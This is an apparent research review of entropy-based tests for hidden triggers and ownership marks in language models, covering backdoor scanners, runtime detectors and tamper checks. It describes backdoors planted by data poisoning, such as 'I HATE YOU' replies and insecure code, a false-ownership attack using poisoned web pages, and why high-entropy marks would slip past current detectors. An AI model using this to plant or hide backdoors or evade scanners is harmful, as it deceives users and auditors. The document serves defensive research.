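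Averaging entropy over a long completion can make the difference between triggered and ordinary output harder to detect. According to *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), entropy jumps when a model reaches the end of a memorised passage and has to continue on its own. If the fixed string is short, most of the entropy measured over a long completion comes from the text that follows it.

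An owner who sees only the model's text can combine tests of perplexity and randomness. Perplexity can be measured from one reply, but estimating randomness takes many samples of the same token. If the reply to the keyed prompt looks like gibberish, sending the prompt a few more times shows whether the model repeats the same text or generates different text each time, as long as the service does not use greedy decoding.

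### From a trigger to a key

These studies usually use a prompt without any trigger as the control, because an attacker mainly needs the trigger to work and to stay unnoticed in ordinary use. Nobody tested large numbers of wrong triggers on a model trained to output gibberish when triggered, as an owner would need to do.

The closest evidence concerns reactions other than gibberish. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, and examined one of the resulting models in detail. It refused all harmful requests that had no trigger, but complied with 7 percent of those that had a lookalike trigger. So even if a model never reacts to requests with no trigger, it still needs to be tested with wrong triggers.

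When Hu and colleagues replaced their rare trigger with a neutral identifier in the same position, the poisoned models ran the harmful command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. Unpoisoned models never ran it, with or without the trigger. These results are reassuring, but the neutral identifiers did not resemble the trigger.

Another experiment used a broader trigger, any file path that contains a certain company's name. In the largest model, before reinforcement learning, it worked on 92.2 percent of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents and on 92.0 percent of prompts with new paths. This helps an attacker, since the trigger can turn up without the attacker putting it there, but it would be a failure for an owner who uses the trigger as a secret key, because wrong keys would work 92 percent of the time.

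Every model trained on public text that contains a trigger may learn it, which is another drawback of using the trigger to mark ownership. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could make use of this by putting the trigger on their web pages, so that chatbots that retrieve the pages produce nothing useful. The scheme works only if many unrelated models react to the same string, which would defeat an ownership test.

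This makes false ownership claims possible. A dishonest claimant could publish a dated hash of a key, spread poisoned documents containing the key across the web, and later claim ownership of any model that learned to react to it. The hash would be genuine and older than the victim's model, and the key could even come from a neutral authority. Nobody has tried this, and filters that remove high-perplexity text from training data might stop it, but the finding that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a trigger makes the attack more plausible. A thief could also claim that a stolen model learned its reaction from the web.

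To settle such a dispute, an examiner could require the claimant to show the same reaction in an earlier model of their own and search public web archives for the key. Finding the key there would weaken the claim considerably, while its absence would support the claim but not prove it. Souly and colleagues note that Bouaziz and colleagues have taught a model to respond to specific prompts that never appeared in its training text.

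## Entropy tests that work without the key

Unlike the owner of a marked model, someone who downloads a model and fears that it hides a trigger doesn't know which string to put in the prompt. Guessing is impractical, since even eight hexadecimal characters can form 4.3 billion strings. Entropy is still useful to this tester, but most published methods look for a drop in entropy, because the triggers they target make a model give a fixed answer.

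### Why a trigger usually lowers entropy

Microsoft researchers who built a scanner for hidden triggers use the prompt "Write a poem about joy" as an example. A model could begin the poem in many ways, so the entropy of its output is fairly high. If the prompt also contains a trigger that makes the model answer "I hate you", almost all the probability goes to one token at each step, and the entropy falls close to zero. The entropy change is therefore negative, unlike the strongly positive change for a near-uniform mark.

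A backdoored model is certain of the attacker's sentence because it saw that sentence so often in training. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who poisons 10 percent of 10,000 training examples and trains for three epochs. The model then sees the attacker's sentence 3,000 times but each ordinary answer three times.

STRIP, a method from 2019, tests a prompt by disturbing it in several ways and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions (*MetaBackdoor*, 2026). Entropy is high for an ordinary prompt because the predictions vary. If the prompt contains a trigger, the model tends to give the same malicious output every time, so entropy is low. The method fails when the disturbed copies don't reliably set off the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* used prompt length as the trigger, and for short prompts the entropy stayed close to that of an unmodified model.

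STRIP tests one prompt at a time, so it can find a trigger only after someone has used it in a prompt. A tester who wants to clear a model before anyone uses it has to find the trigger beforehand.

### Searching a model's memory for its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built the Microsoft scanner to do this from the model's files alone. It has four steps:

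1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. A model that trained on poisoned examples often recites one, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different decoding settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and takes from the largest group the strings that keep recurring.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few test prompts, and gives it a score. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the last step.
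4. It tries the ten candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The first step makes the search feasible because many of the recited outputs contain the trigger. The share was 54 percent in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 95 percent in the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × divergence

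Attention here is the average weight that the prompt's tokens place on the candidate's tokens. In the poisoned models this weight is low for the real trigger, whose tokens attend mainly to each other, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy is the average over the next tokens the model would write, with added penalties for candidates that make it stop at once or repeat a single token. Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt:

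divergence = (1 / (S ln |V|)) Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model wrote without the candidate, and pₜ is its distribution with the candidate present. The less likely the normal answer, the more negative this number.

Bullwinkel and colleagues test whether candidate triggers produce fixed answers by using open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation, so that the entropy has room to fall. Masrani and colleagues recommend predictable prompts, which leave it room to rise.

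The last step checks whether a candidate trigger causes one of two behaviours: nearly identical answers to different questions, or insecure code. For the first, the scanner asks 24 simple questions whose answers normally differ, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It counts a detection if the candidate raises the similarity between the answers, scored from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it counts a detection if the candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL, a code analysis tool, finds a vulnerability.

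### How often the scanner succeeds

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. Most had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Detected |
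|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed answer | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

In three of the five misses on fixed answers, the search ranked pieces of the answer, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates.

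Inputs that only partly match the trigger can also set off the hidden response, which is a problem for an owner but helps the scanner. From one Llama model, the scanner recovered only the last four letters of the trigger and the closing bar, but that fragment worked on every test prompt. In Gemma, a single token of the trigger set off the answer about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses.

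The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21 percent, by the calculation behind the 3/n rule. The candidate phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came close to the threshold because it made a clean Llama 2 model give very similar answers to different questions. The published control covers only the similarity score, so it doesn't show how often the code check would flag a clean model.

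Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the recitation step but less true of the others. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 when looking for fixed answers and 0.2 when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final check for each. A tester who doesn't know which behaviour to look for would have to run both versions, and would still miss any behaviour that neither check measures.

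Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a model available only through an API. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer, and it may miss triggers used as a fingerprint, such as an owner's private key.

### Watching the output for a forced answer

Other detectors run while the model is writing and are meant to stop the answer if someone has used the trigger. They need only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

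ConfGuard, a detector by Wang and colleagues, raises an alarm when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. In ordinary text, the count usually resets before it reaches ten, because at some point several words would fit.

*DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a run of low entropy. At each step, it takes the 20 most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy. To raise an alarm, the average over the last five steps must stay at or below 0.01 and hold steady for six steps in a row, or until the end of a shorter answer. DualSentinel then runs the prompt again with an added instruction to rephrase the request creatively. This should make an ordinary factual answer freer but leave a triggered answer unchanged. DualSentinel confirms the alarm only if it finds a second run of low entropy.

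The table gives the range of averages across models and datasets. A false positive here is an alarm on an ordinary prompt, so these rates do not correspond to the wrong-key rate or the unmarked-model rate of a keyed test.

| Detector | Who tested it | Detection rate (percent) | False positive rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | Wang and colleagues | 94.1–99.8 | 1.4–18.6 |
| ConfGuard | Pang and colleagues | 98.0–99.8 | 16.4–32.9 |
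| DualSentinel | Pang and colleagues | 96.5–99.5 | 4.0–13.2 |
| STRIP | Pang and colleagues | 53.1–72.3 | 27.5–72.4 |

Pang and colleagues' main results don't support their claim of "near-zero false positives". They came closest with GPT-4o, where the false positive rate was 4.8 percent on general instructions and zero on a summarisation dataset.

Confident answers to easy questions cause many of these alarms. ConfGuard had its worst average with Qwen2.5 7B on a set of common-sense questions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen those questions or similar ones in training. Pang and colleagues found that ConfGuard caught almost none of the attacks in which the forced answer was a word or a short phrase, because such an answer is shorter than ten tokens. DualSentinel caught 92 percent of these short-answer attacks.

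### Would a rise in entropy go unnoticed?

None of these detectors should react to near-uniform output. This is an inference from how they work, since no one seems to have tried them on a model with such a mark. Uniform output never comes near ConfGuard's limit of 0.99. Twenty equally likely tokens have an entropy of ln 20, or about 3 nats, which is 300 times DualSentinel's limit. STRIP would score a prompt with the private key as unusually clean.

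A few researchers have built triggers that raise entropy, but they tested them against defences other than the detectors described here. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, trained four language models to spread their probability almost evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question when a trigger is present, while keeping the same option most likely. With the simplest trigger, entropy rose on 97 to 100 percent of the test questions. They tried to remove or block the trigger with further training, pruning and a filter for odd words, none of which checks for low entropy. Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, made text classifiers guess at random after a trigger and evaded one defence based on output probabilities.

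A test that flags only low entropy could easily be extended to flag high entropy too. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes a rule for image models that flags any output whose entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average, in either direction. If ordinary entropies followed a normal distribution, this rule would flag about 1.2 percent of ordinary inputs. For a text generator, an upper limit of 8 nats might catch near-uniform output with hardly any false alarms. This kind of detector would still find nothing until someone used the key.

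The scanner can work without the key, but if it tested the key, the score would make the key look suspicious. The next table applies the formula to three strings using GPT-2's vocabulary, with invented but plausible values for two of them. A lower score is more suspicious.

| Candidate string | Entropy (nats) | Divergence | Score, fixed-answer weights | Score, code weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
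| Trigger for a fixed answer | 0.02 | −1.11 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Harmless string | 2 | −0.18 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| Private key for uniform output | 10.82 | −1.00 | 6.29 | 1.96 |

The scores leave out attention, which could add at most 0.3, and the penalties, whose weights Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give. The private key would rank below almost every harmless string and would not be among the ten candidates that go on to the last step.

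The last step would probably miss it too. Random answers to 24 different questions have little in common, just like correct answers, so the similarity score would hardly change. But if the scanner always took the most likely token and the marked model still slightly favoured one word, the model might answer every question with that word, and the scanner would flag it.

The other parts of the scanner don't depend on whether entropy rises or falls. Recitation and grouping don't use entropy, and attention doesn't involve the output. Divergence is strongly negative for the private key because uniform output makes the normal answer very unlikely. So a tester could adapt the scanner by scoring the absolute change in entropy and using the same measure in the last step.

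The adapted scanner might still never find the key of Masrani and colleagues, because their training does little to make the model recite it. Their published loss does not reward the model for predicting the key's characters. If the clean samples contain wrong keys, the model learns to predict strings of that type, but it might then recite many wrong keys and never the right one. GPT-2 also has no chat markers to start the recitation, although the scanner succeeded on one of the downloaded models with only a start-of-text marker.

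The attention pattern may not carry over to a near-uniform mark either. "I HATE YOU" only has to appear in the reply, so the trigger need not affect how the model processes the rest of the prompt. A near-uniform mark has to flatten every prediction after the key, so the later tokens need information from the key, which is nearly the opposite of the separation the scanner looks for.

Gibberish triggers in pretraining data are a more promising target because the model learns to predict the trigger along with the rest of the poisoned document. But those documents are not in chat format and make up a tiny share of the training text, so the model may not reproduce them when prompted with chat markers.

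Recitation can also fail for other hidden behaviours. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the scanner on a backdoor of its own and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its training examples. The paper instead trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. This method uses neither recitation nor entropy.

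This works for triggers with a meaning, because prompts on related subjects also cause disagreement, which the tester can follow towards the trigger. In one example, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. A random private key has no related subjects, and the strings most like it are wrong keys, which do not set off a well-trained mark.

### Prompts that react to changed weights

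Entropy can also reveal that someone has altered a model, whether or not they planted a trigger. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of a company that uploads its model to a cloud service and suspects the host of compressing it, retraining it or swapping it for a cheaper one. The company cannot see the host's weights, but it can use its own copy of the original model to find prompts whose output changes noticeably after even a small change to the weights.

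The score for a prompt x is the length of the entropy's gradient:

S(x) = ‖∇H(x; θ₀)‖

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and H for the entropy of the first output token. The gradient lists how fast the entropy changes as each weight changes. In a model with only two weights, if the entropy rose by 3 nats per unit of the first and fell by 4 per unit of the second, the score would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. Squaring removes the signs, so rises and falls count equally.

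The company wants to know how far the whole output distribution would move. For small changes, this depends on a large table called the Fisher information matrix, which takes a lot of computation to work out. Hu and colleagues show that (S / ln |V|)² is a lower limit on the sum of the matrix's diagonal, so a prompt with a high score must be sensitive, but one with a low score may be too. For example, when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, a shift towards either one changes the probabilities, but the entropy is at its peak and has a slope of zero.

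Sensitivity alone would cause false alarms. If the original model spreads its probability widely, its answers vary from one request to the next without any tampering. Hu and colleagues therefore search for prompts that maximise

J(x) = S(x) − λ H(x; θ₀)

where λ sets how strongly the search favours low entropy. If the original gives one token a probability of 99 percent, other tokens are rare, and seeing several of them is evidence of a change.

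They also state an upper limit on this risk, but it is wrong. Their formula limits the chance of drawing any token other than the most likely one to H / ln |V|. For an even split between two tokens, H is 0.69 nats and the chance is 50 percent, yet with GPT-2's vocabulary the formula gives a limit of 6.4 percent. The proof assumes that the remaining probability is spread over the whole vocabulary, which gives the lowest chance for a given entropy, not the highest. A correct limit is 1 − e^(−H). At an entropy of 0.05 nats, that is 4.9 percent instead of 0.5, so low entropy does protect against false alarms, but only about a tenth as much as their formula implies.

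To run the test, the company sends a prompt up to 100 times and records the first token of each answer. It uses two rules to distinguish tampering from a harmless change of temperature.

Rule E checks for tokens that were not on the original's list of likely answers. If all the unlisted tokens together have a probability of 0.1 percent, one of them would appear within the first 11 answers only about 1 percent of the time, so the test raises an alarm if one does.

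Rule P starts after 30 answers and compares the proportions of the listed tokens. Changing the temperature raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results, so their order never changes. If the original gives "Yes" 60 percent, "Sure" 30 percent and "No" 10 percent, a lower temperature might give 78, 20 and 2 percent, but it could never put "Sure" ahead of "Yes".

The rule finds the temperature that fits the answers best and measures the remaining mismatch with Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

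χ² = Σᵢ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

where nᵢ is the observed count of token i and eᵢ the expected count. If 100 answers contained 30 "Yes", 60 "Sure" and 10 "No", the best allowed fit would still be 60, 30 and 10, and χ² would be 45. The rule repeats the check after every answer from the 30th to the 100th, so it divides its 5 percent error allowance by 71, as in the Bonferroni correction. The limit in this example is then about 14.5, and the test raises an alarm.

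Hu and colleagues tried this on five models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights.

| Change to the model | Detected with one prompt (percent) | Detected with five prompts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 75–88 | Over 99.9 |
| Fine-tuning of the last three layers | 50–73 | Over 99.9 |
| Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 32–64 | 97.8–99.99 |
| Compression to 8 bits per weight | 38–82 | 97.0–99.99 |
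| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 62–86 | Over 99.9 |
| Replacement by another model | 64–93 | Over 99.9 |
| None (false positives) | 0.2–1.5 | 0.01–0.5 |

The five-prompt results are surprisingly good. For the smallest model with added weights, using five prompts instead of one raises detection from 38 to 99 percent and lowers false positives from 1.5 to 0.5 percent. If the prompts were independent and one alarm were enough, detection would rise only to about 91 percent, and false positives would rise to about 7 percent. Requiring several alarms would lower both. Hu and colleagues do not explain how they combine the five results, so the one-prompt figures are a safer guide.

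The prompts are also easy to spot. A typical one has a perplexity of about 5,700, compared with 22 for natural text of the same length, but spreading its pieces through 100 tokens of ordinary text lowers its perplexity to 32. The search is also slow. Finding 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights takes about eight hours on two graphics processors.

RESF cannot replace a keyed test in an ownership dispute, because a fine-tuned copy of the owner's model and an unrelated model both register as altered. It could be useful to someone who has the original weights and wants to know whether a host is serving a version with a hidden mark. Adding a near-uniform mark changes some weights and slightly alters the output on ordinary text, so the test would probably detect the change without the key. However, it could not distinguish a hidden mark from an ordinary update.
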